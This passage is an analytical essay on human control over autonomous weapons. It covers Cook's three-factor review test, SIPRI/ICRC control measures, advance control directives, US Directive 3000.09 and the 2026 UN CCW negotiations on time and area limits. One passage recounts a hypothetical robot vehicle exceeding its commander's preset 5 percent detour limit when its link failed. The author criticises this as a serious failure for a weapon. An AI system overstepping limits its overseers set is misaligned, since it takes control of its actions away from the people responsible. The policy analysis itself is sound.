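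Most autonomous weapons are currently used in settings near the easier end of this range. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars, warships and similar objects. These targets are military by nature and rarely look like civilian objects. In most cases, civilians are absent from the area or the users keep them out. Many of the weapons are also fixed in place, which limits what they can reach.

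Mines are again the exception, and even for other weapons the practice does not remove all risk. Hacking, false signals and unexpected interactions between weapons can cause a wrong strike. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime because an enemy is trying to deceive them. An error rate measured in a peacetime test may therefore be too low to use as p in the formula.

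The organisation warns that these limits are loosening. It points to the rapid adoption of AI in choosing targets, the development of swarms, greater autonomy in weapons generally, and a wider range of targets and places, including through offensive loitering munitions. Only the last directly concerns the surroundings, but the others could lead to more strikes or make strikes harder for people to predict.

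The ICRC gives no figures for how much practice has changed, and much of what it cites concerns research, investment and capabilities. In a 2021 report it cites, United Nations experts on Libya described drones hunting retreating forces and said the drones could attack without a data link. They did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target in combat.

Defense One also describes greater autonomy as "creeping into" drone defence on land, and gives the Marine Corps' MADIS as its example. In Ukraine, drones that can reportedly identify targets automatically are attacking Russian convoys on roads, where a truck is much easier to confuse with civilian traffic than a radar is. There is therefore good evidence that developers are moving towards harder targets and busier places, but much weaker evidence that weapons already choose their own targets there without a person's approval.

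### Would precise weapons do less harm in a city?

The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Supporters of the technology reply that wars will take place in cities anyway, and that a precise autonomous weapon may do less harm there than an unguided shell. The United States made a version of this argument at the Geneva talks in 2018.

The case for precision is strong. Suppose half of an artillery piece's shells land within 100 metres of its aim point, and only a hit within 10 metres will destroy the target. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in each direction, a single shell has a 0.7 percent chance of destroying the target, and the crew must fire about 100 shells for an even chance. Nearly all of those shells land elsewhere in the neighbourhood. A guided weapon that lands within 5 metres half the time has a 94 percent chance of destroying the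 target with one shot.

But this comparison concerns guidance, and a precisely guided weapon does not have to select its own target. A person can pick out a building on a video feed and send the same weapon at it. Precise guidance also does not correct a mistaken target, so an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a family's truck as an army truck will hit it just as precisely.

The Ukrainian figures on automatic final guidance have the same limitation. Needing fewer drones for each target should mean that fewer armed drones crash in the wrong place. However, a pilot had normally chosen the target, and the figures measure successful attacks rather than civilian casualties.

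Machines could also reduce harm if they made fewer mistakes in selecting targets than tired or frightened soldiers do. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machines could outperform people at recognising objects only in narrow conditions, such as sorting pictures from an online database, and that they were poor at interpreting context and intent. Image recognition has improved considerably since then, but this solves only part of the problem, because a picture of a truck often does not show whether the truck is a lawful target.

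Whether autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths in cities depends heavily on which weapons they replace. An army that would otherwise shell a district with unguided artillery might well kill fewer civilians with autonomous drones, particularly if jamming prevents pilots from steering them. If the drones replace a pilot who can watch the street and call off an attack, civilians lose that protection. Testing the claim would require records of civilian casualties from similar attacks on similar targets with each kind of weapon, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for autonomous weapons in cities. The comparison would also have to include the number of attacks, because a weapon that causes half as much harm each time will still cause more in total if commanders use it three times as often.

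## Setting limits before launch

A commander who cannot supervise a weapon after launch can still decide beforehand what it may attack, where, and for how long. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) calls this prior control and distinguishes it from real-time control, which means acting while the situation unfolds. Prior control gives people time to think and take advice, but they know less about what the weapon will encounter. With real-time control they have current information, if the communications link can carry it, but may not have time to use it. The paper recommends making as many of the moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute changes.

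When a crew launches a guided torpedo at a ship, they have already made the moral decision, and the torpedo only carries it out. It is less clear that people have already made the decision when a naval mine explodes on recognising the sound of a certain kind of ship, and less clear still when an uncrewed vessel is programmed to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. The more loosely people describe the target, the more depends on the machine's classification. Van Diggelen and colleagues see no sharp boundary between these cases and leave the distinction to expert judgement.

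### Cook's three-factor test

Cook proposes a test for the lawyers and officials who review a weapon, both during development and before deployment. They would assess three factors:

- **Duration.** This is the time between the loss of direct human control and the last moment at which the weapon could strike. Direct control means that an operator can abort or divert the attack, so duration is the same as the unsupervised interval.
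- **Area.** Reviewers consider the size of the space in which the weapon may operate, or which it is able to reach, and what kind of place it is. A large stretch of open sea or uninhabited desert may score better than a few city blocks.
- **Discernment.** This covers how well the weapon can tell objects apart and how much it has to establish before it strikes. Ideally, it would also distinguish between valid military targets and take account of the circumstances of each strike, which is more than the legal duty of distinction requires.

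Land mines rank lowest on discernment. Bombs that fly to set coordinates and interceptors that engage a certain signature rank in the middle. A drone sent to find one particular target ranks highest, because it strikes only if it identifies that target and its estimate of collateral damage is within the limit a person set before launch.

Reviewers judge the factors together, so a weapon that scores badly on one or two must score highly on the rest. A long patrol may be acceptable over empty ocean if the weapon recognises only one type of warship, but not over a city.

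The area a weapon is permitted to enter can be much smaller than the area it can reach. Suppose software confines a munition to 10 square kilometres, but it can fly 450 km. If jamming disables its navigation, it could in principle end up anywhere in a circle of about 636,000 square kilometres. Reviewers should base their assessment on the smaller area only if they have good reason to think the limit will hold when an enemy interferes.

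### A mine, a missile and an uncrewed vessel

Cook applies the test to three systems but gives no numerical scores. The table puts his assessments into words.

| System | Duration | Area | Discernment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel land mine | Very poor, because the mine never switches itself off | Depends on where the army lays it | Very poor | Likely to fail |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | Good, at several minutes | Good, within about 100 km and thousands of feet up | Good, because it follows the target the crew chose | Scores much higher than the mine |
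| ACTUV, as Cook imagines it | Poor, at up to 90 days | Mixed, because it could cross civilian shipping routes | Unknown, but presumably specific to submarines | Somewhere in between |

A soldier, a child playing football or a grazing goat can set off an anti-personnel mine. Anti-vehicle mines are somewhat more selective, since only something heavy should set them off, but a large truck can do so as well as a tank. Each mine endangers only a few feet of ground, though armies usually lay many over a wide area. Laying them in the Korean demilitarized zone would improve their score for area.

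Anti-personnel mines could pass review only if an army laid them where there were no civilians and removed them as soon as the war ended or civilians began to arrive. Reviewers would be relying on the army's promise to remove the mines later, which it might be unable to keep if it retreated.

Cook wrongly describes ACTUV as an uncrewed submarine and suggests that it should surface regularly to contact an operator. DARPA's prototype was an unarmed surface vessel that could use ordinary radio and satellite links throughout its voyage. His assessment fits a hypothetical armed submarine better than the prototype.

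His remedies are still useful. He proposes regular contact, a smaller patrol area and a narrower description of the target, so designers can use the test to improve a weapon as well as to reject it.

### A close-in gun at sea and in port

Cook does not score the Phalanx gun, but applying his test to it reveals a weakness in the test. Suppose a ship's gun engages missiles at 1.5 km with rounds that fly at 1,000 metres a second, and the system needs 5 seconds to respond. At sea, the ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile at 27.6 km, as in the earlier example. In a busy port, hills and buildings hide the missile until it is 5 km away.

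| | Open sea | Busy port |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 or 2 seconds | 1 or 2 seconds |
| Area | Good, with few ships nearby | Poor, with ships, homes and workers in range |
| Discernment | Middling | Middling, with more aircraft and boats to confuse it |
| Decision window, missile at 300 m/s | 80 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Decision window, missile at 900 m/s | 22 seconds | None |

The gun passes the test easily at sea. In port the result is unclear, because the gun scores poorly for area and only moderately for discernment, but excellently for duration. It gets the duration score because an operator can order it to cease fire at any moment, but against the fast missile in port the operator would have no time to give that order. The test measures how long the gun operates unsupervised, but not how long the operator has to decide.

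A footnote in Cook's paper points to a solution. He agrees with Human Rights Watch that if a weapon acts too fast for its supervisor to intervene in practice, people should treat it as fully autonomous, but he does not apply this to his definition of duration. If reviewers did, they would count control as lost when the crew switched the gun to automatic. A gun left in that mode for 12 hours in port would then have an unsupervised interval of 12 hours instead of 2 seconds. It would score poorly on both duration and area, and its middling discernment could not make up for that.

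This change would also prevent designers from earning a good score with a stop button that nobody has time to press. Reviewers would have to decide how many seconds a person needs to use the button, and the driving experiments suggest that eight is a more realistic minimum than two or three.

### Three kinds of control measure

Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, offer a broader scheme that does take account of what an operator can do. They divide control measures into three kinds:

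- **Controls on the weapon.** These limit the type of target, the target profile, the area, the running time and the force of the explosion. Planners can also enter a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, or make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its limits.
- **Controls on the surroundings.** The users choose a place without civilians or keep civilians out while the weapon is active.
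- **Controls through people.** Operators watch the weapon, and can veto a strike, take over or switch the weapon off. This also requires training and a display that they can understand.

They expect users to need all three kinds of control in most foreseeable situations. If one kind is weak, the others must be stricter. In their example, a ship faces so many missiles at once that its operators can't keep up, so the crew must set tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. In the port example, the navy could block the gun from firing towards the town, restrict it to very fast objects and keep aircraft away. If none of this were possible, the crew could leave the gun in a mode that requires approval and accept a greater risk to the ship.

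This resembles Cook's balancing but allows less compensation. Users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the particular place, and must exercise judgement over the particular attack. Careful decisions by designers and testers years earlier cannot replace that judgement.

The scheme is also stricter when the targets are people. Because a person's legal status can change in a moment, Boulanin and colleagues think weapons used against people would probably need human supervision or direct remote control in all circumstances. Weapons used against objects might not need supervision in a few narrow cases. Under Cook's test, by contrast, a short duration and a remote area could in principle make up for poor discernment even if the targets were people.

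Supervision requires a lot of people, however. The report cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

**Nh = Nv + Np + 1**

A drone team needs one person per vehicle, one per payload and a safety officer. One drone with one payload therefore needs three people, and forty such drones need 81. With fewer people, errors may go unnoticed, while too many people coordinate badly. An army is unlikely to provide 81 people for forty cheap drones, but it can program the same limits into all forty at little extra cost. This makes limits set in advance attractive for swarms, even though nobody may notice if those limits are wrong.

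### Advance control directives

Planners could put these limits in what Devitt calls an advance control directive, a formal document that a commander signs before launch. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. The military version would cover the period when nobody can usefully intervene, either because the weapon acts too fast or because so little happens for weeks that nobody can keep paying attention.

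The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down fast engagements so that people could work through each decision, and speed up slow ones. A ten-second engagement slowed sixtyfold takes ten minutes. A 90-day patrol played a thousand times faster takes a little over two hours.

The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, and the missions the commander authorises. It would set out the legal rules and the risks the commander is willing to accept, and name the people responsible for each part. It would also cover safety procedures, recovery of a damaged weapon, and the records the weapon must keep for later review.

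The commander also has to decide what the weapon will not do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that comes across a stranded boat should help if this would reveal its own position. Doing nothing may harm people, and the commander would be responsible for that too.

Devitt argues only that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, there should be a directive that explains why and allows others to check. Signing the directive would not make an unacceptable weapon acceptable. The commander must also receive all the relevant facts, because someone who signs based on selective information has not decided freely and cannot bear full moral responsibility for the decision.

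Advance care directives in medicine are not an encouraging precedent. Devitt acknowledges that they have helped some people, such as dementia patients and elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but she also notes that much research has found no link between directives and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations cannot cover every combination of illness and treatment. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they know how to plan for, and that the machine will not depart from its instructions. That makes the machine more predictable, but many care directives fail because circumstances change, and the machine will still follow a directive that has become outdated.

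### Meaningful human command

Devitt uses the phrase "meaningful human command" for this kind of directive, under which a machine carries out actions that a commander has authorised in advance. *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a looser arrangement. The commander would tell the machine the purpose of the mission, the desired result and the acceptable risks, and let it work out how to proceed. The machine could also divide up the task and delegate parts to other machines. Many Western armies already treat junior officers this way, under a doctrine called mission command.

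One objection to the word "control" is that it implies machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them. Continuous control also relies on radio links that an enemy can cut, and it gives up the speed that armies buy autonomous systems for.

A fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital illustrates how limits can be set before launch. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to ask for guidance if a change would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, but it does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without guidance. The commander approves the detour when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

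Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, which it probably is for an ambulance, but it would be a serious failure for a weapon. The system exceeded the 5 percent limit when the link went down, which is when a limit set in advance matters most. If a munition went 7 percent beyond its permitted area because that seemed to serve the mission, it might be searching over a village.

The comparison with junior officers also has limits, because an officer can understand why an order exists and can be punished for exceeding it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and want guardrails on what machines may do. But they don't expect to predict everything a machine will do, and prefer to shape its choices through constraints and preferences. This is hard to reconcile with the SIPRI and ICRC requirement that users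 be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects. A commander could still use their approach for the route and timing of a mission, while fixing limits on targets, area and duration that the machine could not relax.

### Does control require a chance to stop the attack?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, takes the strictest view. According to Cook, ICRAC proposed in 2014 that commanders should know everything relevant about the target and its surroundings, and be able to respond if anything has changed since planning. It also called for a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Limits set before launch could not meet these conditions by themselves.

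A later ICRAC report is more flexible. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue that any single formula will be too strict for some weapons or too permissive for others. By default, a person should select the target or choose from several that a program suggests, which are levels 1 and 2 on Sharkey's scale. States could agree on exceptions in the form of "if-then" rules, based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works:

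- If planners have already identified and mapped the target, a person may only need to approve the attack (level 3). The same may apply to targets that appear later, if the setting is orderly and a person confirms that no civilians are there.
- If the weapon defends a vehicle or site with people in it, a supervisor with a veto may be enough (level 4). Phalanx is one of their examples.
- If the weapon loiters, learns or works in a swarm, this always counts in favour of more human control.

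They allow no exception for level 5, full autonomy. They also reject a Dutch proposal to have commanders exercise control while planning an attack. Planning does little to control strikes on targets that appear only after launch, especially near civilians.

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Wood (2026) argues that people have meaningful control over a weapon, even one that nobody can supervise, if they set its parameters, limit its deployment and tie each use to a particular human decision. The weapon then extends its users' will instead of replacing it. He calls some stricter definitions of meaningful control "bans in disguise" because no fully autonomous weapon could meet them.

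Wood compares a weapon whose limits must be set before launch to a smart thermostat that he can set only in the morning. The thermostat senses his temperature and adjusts his office to keep him comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, even though a visiting colleague has an illness that the cold makes worse. Wood thinks he controlled the thermostat all along and failed in his duty by forgetting about his colleague.

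This is a good argument about responsibility, since the person who set the thermostat cannot blame it for the result, but it shows less about control. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to do three things: prevent unlawful harm when a machine goes wrong, make someone accountable, and leave moral decisions to people. Wood's morning setting makes him accountable, but it cannot protect a colleague who arrives unexpectedly at noon. Someone who could turn up the heating at that point would prevent the harm.

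The value of being able to stop an attack depends on what a person could learn after launch. They could learn very little during a 10-second flight, but during a 2.5-hour patrol over land they could learn enough to save civilians who have since arrived. If the weapon is searching for a warship in remote ocean, even hours of extra information may not change the decision. Wood is therefore right that limits set before launch can sometimes be enough, but because this depends on the attack's length and location, it cannot justify unsupervised weapons in general.

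### Would the trade-offs leave a grey area?

Cook concedes that critics would expect his test to leave a large grey area that states would exploit. He answers that the rule of proportionality is just as vague, and that lawyers and judges worldwide are used to weighing several factors.

Weapon reviews usually take place in private, within the government that wants the weapon, whereas judges normally hear both sides and explain their decisions. Cook does not specify how to combine the scores for duration, area and discernment, so even reviewers who agree on every score may reach different results. Suppose they give a weapon 2 out of 10 for duration, 9 for area and 8 for discernment, and the pass mark is 6. The weapon passes if they use the ordinary average, which is 6.3, but fails with 5.2 if they multiply the scores and take the cube root, which penalises a very low score more heavily.

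The false-match formula could replace some of this guesswork, because its factors multiply. A munition can search for ten times as long with the same expected number of false matches if its sensor makes mistakes a tenth as often. However, the formula does not cover objects that the sensor recognises correctly but that stopped being lawful targets after launch.

Fixed categories have unclear boundaries too. Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception for weapons that defend people, but Cook points out that defence is hard to separate from attack. A system might respond to incoming missiles by firing at their launchers in another country, or fire just before it expects a launch. The exception would be safer if it covered only weapons that hit incoming munitions. Cook's test could likewise set a maximum for each factor, so that a good score for area could never offset an unlimited duration.

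### Can anyone foresee enough?

No directive can list everything that might happen in a war, especially when an enemy is trying to cause surprises. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports a truck with 95 percent confidence when the object is actually cardboard wheels that an enemy put there to fool it. The planners' instructions for trucks would then apply to the decoy.

Planners don't have to foresee every situation if they list the few conditions in which the weapon may attack and forbid it from attacking in any others. This works only if the weapon can detect when it is outside those conditions. For example, an order to hold fire near civilians is useless if the sensor does not recognise them.

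Limits on time and area are more dependable because a weapon can follow them without interpreting what its sensors detect. It needs only a working clock to stop after 20 minutes. It must be able to determine its position to stay within an area, which jamming can make difficult. These limits can't prevent a mistake inside the permitted time and area, but they restrict how many people an unforeseen mistake can affect.

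### Would real-time control ban accepted weapons?

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, whom Cook quotes, object that ICRAC's 2014 conditions describe a kind of control that has rarely existed. People have used weapons without a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and even a thrown rock can't be stopped after release. They argue that a definition that excludes such weapons does little to clarify what is new about autonomy.

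This is a strong objection to requiring that people be able to stop every attack until impact. Such a rule would forbid ordinary artillery shells and the AMRAAM. But a thrown rock lands within seconds and is usually aimed at something the thrower chose, neither of which is true of a Harpy.

The objection is much weaker against Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM has selected the target, which meets their default rule, and Phalanx falls under their exception for defence. Their ban on level 5 would still cover the Harpy when nobody can call it off, and naval mines that select their own targets, which navies have long used. Wood's phrase "bans in disguise" only partly fits this part of their proposal, because they state the ban openly.

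Long use does not prove that people control a weapon. Armies used anti-personnel mines for generations before many states banned them, and the mines were no easier to control during that time. A naval mine in a remote strait that ships have been warned to avoid may merit an exception because it endangers few civilians, but that reason would not apply to a munition searching a busy road.

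## What the rules require on time and place

No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class, so a commander who launches one has to follow IHL and any limits set by their own country. The United States has one of the more detailed public policies. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives no general test of what is appropriate.

### Time and area in US policy

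The directive requires testers to show that a weapon will complete an engagement within a time frame and geographic area that fit what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. The 2012 version mentioned only the time frame.

Both limits depend on what the commander intends. A commander who wants a munition to search a whole province for nine hours meets the requirement if the munition stays in the province and stops after nine hours. The clause is still worth having, because it forbids a weapon from searching beyond its planned time or area. It also restricts what designers can have a munition do when it loses its radio link, because a munition that has run out of time and cannot reach its operator has to stop.

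Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from this review, including those that protect a crewed ship, vehicle or base against time-critical or saturation attacks. These defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, may target only objects, not people. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and a legal review, and stay within the intended time and area.

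An attack happens too fast for a crew to approve every burst from such a gun, but that is a poor reason to skip a review that would take place years earlier. A better reason is that navies have used these guns for decades and know how they behave. That reason is weaker on land, yet the exemption applies equally to a gun in mid-ocean and one at a base beside a town.

### An overdue update

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon (now the Department of War) until 3 September to update it and ordered yearly reviews. In mid-August the department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the January 2023 version. No replacement seems to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

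The memorandum calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but its instruction on the directive does not mention time or area. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in autonomous warfare policy. NOTUS reports in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that Democrats in Congress worry the administration wants to undermine safety protocols and human input.

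The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, gives some grounds for concern. According to NDTV, it states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. This does not mean that the time-and-area clause will be dropped. Such a clause matters most for completely autonomous weapons, because nobody can correct them after launch.

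### What happened to the UN draft

In the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Norway wants to limit how many engagements a weapon can carry out before someone has to authorise it again. Singapore, with air defence in mind, opposes any rule requiring a person to intervene within seconds.

The convention's expert group had already called in 2023 for limits on targets, duration and geographical scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's members then asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years.

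The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, contains five measures through which states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Two main sources show what happened to these measures afterwards. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the draft report of July 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the debate in the group's last week, when delegates were discussing new wording from the chair. The table splits the December measures into their parts.

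| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | In the chair's wording in the last week, though Israel wanted to shorten it |
| Limits on types of targets, duration and geographical scope | In the chair's wording in the last week |
| A limit on the number of engagements | Missing from the chair's wording in the last week |
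| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | In the chair's wording, which allowed changes that a human carries out or authorises |
| Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Apparently kept |
| A defined perimeter | Probably gone by July |
| A restriction to military objects | Gone by July, according to the ICRC |

The December draft put the perimeter and the restriction to military objects in a single item. The ICRC counts four measures in the July draft instead of five and objects that the restriction is gone, so the whole item, including the perimeter, seems to have been dropped. The limit on geographical scope serves part of the same purpose. But the December draft offered that limit as one way of controlling a weapon's effects, whereas the perimeter clause called directly for confining the weapon to a defined space.

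The text the group adopted on 4 September is less certain. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the adopted report requires control and human judgment and includes measures for exercising them, but he did not list the measures. The clause on mission parameters apparently survived, because Türkiye referred to it on the last day. It is unclear whether the limit on the number of engagements was restored.

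Losing that limit would matter most for weapons that can strike more than once. A drone carrying several missiles could make one mistaken strike after another, while a single-use munition can make only one. If the drone needed new authorisation after each strike, someone would have a chance to notice the first mistake. The draft also contained the broader term "scale", and a limit on scale could include the number of engagements, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted that number named because it gives armed forces more concrete guidance. The limit would also have to apply to a swarm as a whole, since forty single-use munitions can make forty mistakes with one engagement each.

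The rules would cover a wide range of weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded shortly before adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. It includes a weapon that chooses among the members of a class of targets, but not one that attacks a particular formation chosen by the people planning the attack. The Harpy NG would therefore count. Patriot presumably would too, even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode, because it is capable of more than that mode allows.

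### Military objectives by nature

Under IHL, some objects are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Others become military objectives only because of their location or how an armed force uses or intends to use them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use. The December draft used the looser phrase "military objects", but the ICRC treats that wording as an earlier form of the restriction it wants.

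The restriction matters partly because some objects are lawful targets for only part of a munition's patrol. Suppose soldiers use a bus for one hour of a nine-hour patrol. If the munition is equally likely to find the bus at any point in the patrol, the chance that soldiers are using it at that moment is one in nine. A tank will almost certainly still be a lawful target, so the restriction removes much of this problem. People near the tank would still be in danger, and the sensor could still mistake something else for a tank.

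The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed wording covers any weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful strikes, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire them. Anews reports that after the Review Conference the ICRC repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons as well, and to restrict all others.

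The ICRC called the July draft a strong enough basis for starting treaty negotiations, even without either addition, and urged states to preserve its level of detail. This was a sensible tactic in a forum where any member can block a text, but it meant the ICRC endorsed a draft that no longer contained one of the limits it considers indispensable.

### Does anyone have to be able to step in?

The longest argument in the last week was about what a person must be able to do once a weapon is running. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this would seem to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It added that nobody could intervene meaningfully when an incoming threat is seconds away.

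Norway argued that when the law requires a person to make a judgement, that person must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that time. It denied that the proposal meant constant control. A judgement before activation is sometimes enough, but not always, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

Singapore's example is air defence, which has a very short decision window, while Norway's concern applies to weapons that run long enough for circumstances to change. A rule could require some means of stopping any weapon that operates for more than a few minutes away from the force it defends. This would not affect Singapore's air defences, but it would affect a munition on a long patrol, where there is real disagreement.

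Israel went further and did not want the text to imply that a person must make a determination for each use. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through design, operational limits, planning and activation. Pakistan answered that a commander might act with complete diligence and still have no capacity to constrain the weapon. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Relying on preparation alone is weak because careful preparation does not guarantee that capacity.

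States also disagreed about word order. The July draft used "human judgement and control" and made clear that this need not mean constant direct control. In the last week the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", and that order prevailed. Israel supported the change because it thought the old order suggested continuous human control. Norway and Pakistan preferred the old order, partly because "control" without "human" in front of it might include a machine's control over itself.

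On 4 September, just before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control. It said the clause on mission parameters allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a human has already authorised. It also said the word "must" in the report reflects only obligations each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the report would not bind it to the protocol's rules on precautions.

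Türkiye was right that the rules do not require constant human control, and few delegations were asking for it. Even the ICRC told the meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. IHL does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. If a munition is on a long patrol over a busy road, though, it is hard to see how anyone could control its effects without being able to call it off.

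### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group sent its report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the convention's 128 members. But the convention works by consensus, so even a large majority cannot start negotiations if one member objects.

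Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and it failed. Russia's procedural objections had already forced negotiators to cancel several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Negotiators reached a compromise after four in the morning.

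The compromise gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. But the UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish one by the end of 2026, and the agreement guarantees only further work until 2028.

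The three opponents do not reject human control, but they would leave the limits on time and area to the state that uses the weapon. In September Russia called human control an important way to ensure compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Israel also regards existing IHL as sufficient and wanted the draft's measures presented as practical tools that states may use where appropriate. According to Pakistan's description of the United States' proposal, the United States was willing to have people give effect to their judgement through direct or indirect control, including steps they take before using the weapon.

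States that want a treaty could try to negotiate one elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents could not block the talks. But they could refuse to join the treaty, and without the United States, Russia and Israel, it would not bind some of the main producers of these weapons. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

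### What the wording would allow

The drafts deal with time mainly by limiting how long a weapon operates, and they set no minimum for how long a person gets to decide. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" and to provide training and understandable interfaces, but a state could do all of this and still give an operator one second to veto a strike. Directive 3000.09 also sets no minimum decision time.

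The words "and/or" weaken the December draft's limit on the unsupervised interval. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism that destroys or disables it. States can choose either measure, so a munition that nobody can recall would satisfy the clause if it destroyed itself after nine hours. The clause would require both measures if it used only "and".

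The limits on area are similarly loose, since a well-defined perimeter can still surround a whole city. However, the December draft prohibits any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Whether a use violates this prohibition depends partly on what the area contains. A patrol that would almost certainly hit the wrong object on busy land should violate it there, but might not over remote ocean. But the force planning the attack makes this assessment itself, and it usually knows more about the weapon than anyone who might challenge its estimate.

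The legal force of the measures is also weak. In December, the wording was that states "should" take them. Bangladesh complained in the last week that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options, and the ICRC insisted that all the measures were necessary even though their details would vary. Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording as a clever solution because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped delegations agree, but an officer applying the rule will still need to know whether the measures are mandatory.

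### Should the rules contain numbers?

No draft gives a number of seconds, hours or square kilometres. The ICRC pointed out in September that the measures prescribe no thresholds, though its own proposals contain none either. The dispute in Geneva has therefore been mainly about whether limits should be compulsory, and far less about how large they should be.

There are good reasons to let the figures depend on context. No single limit on area suits both open ocean and busy land. Sensors and guidance are improving quickly and treaties take years to amend, so a fixed figure could soon be out of date. A published limit would also help the enemy. If every munition had to stop searching after 30 minutes, a radar crew that heard one coming would know how long to keep its transmitter off.

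Limits without figures are easy to ignore. Before the Dhahran attack, for example, the US Army warned Patriot crews about "very long run times" but did not say after how many hours they should restart the system. Figures also make it possible to check afterwards whether somebody broke a rule, which is difficult if the rule requires only an "appropriate" duration.

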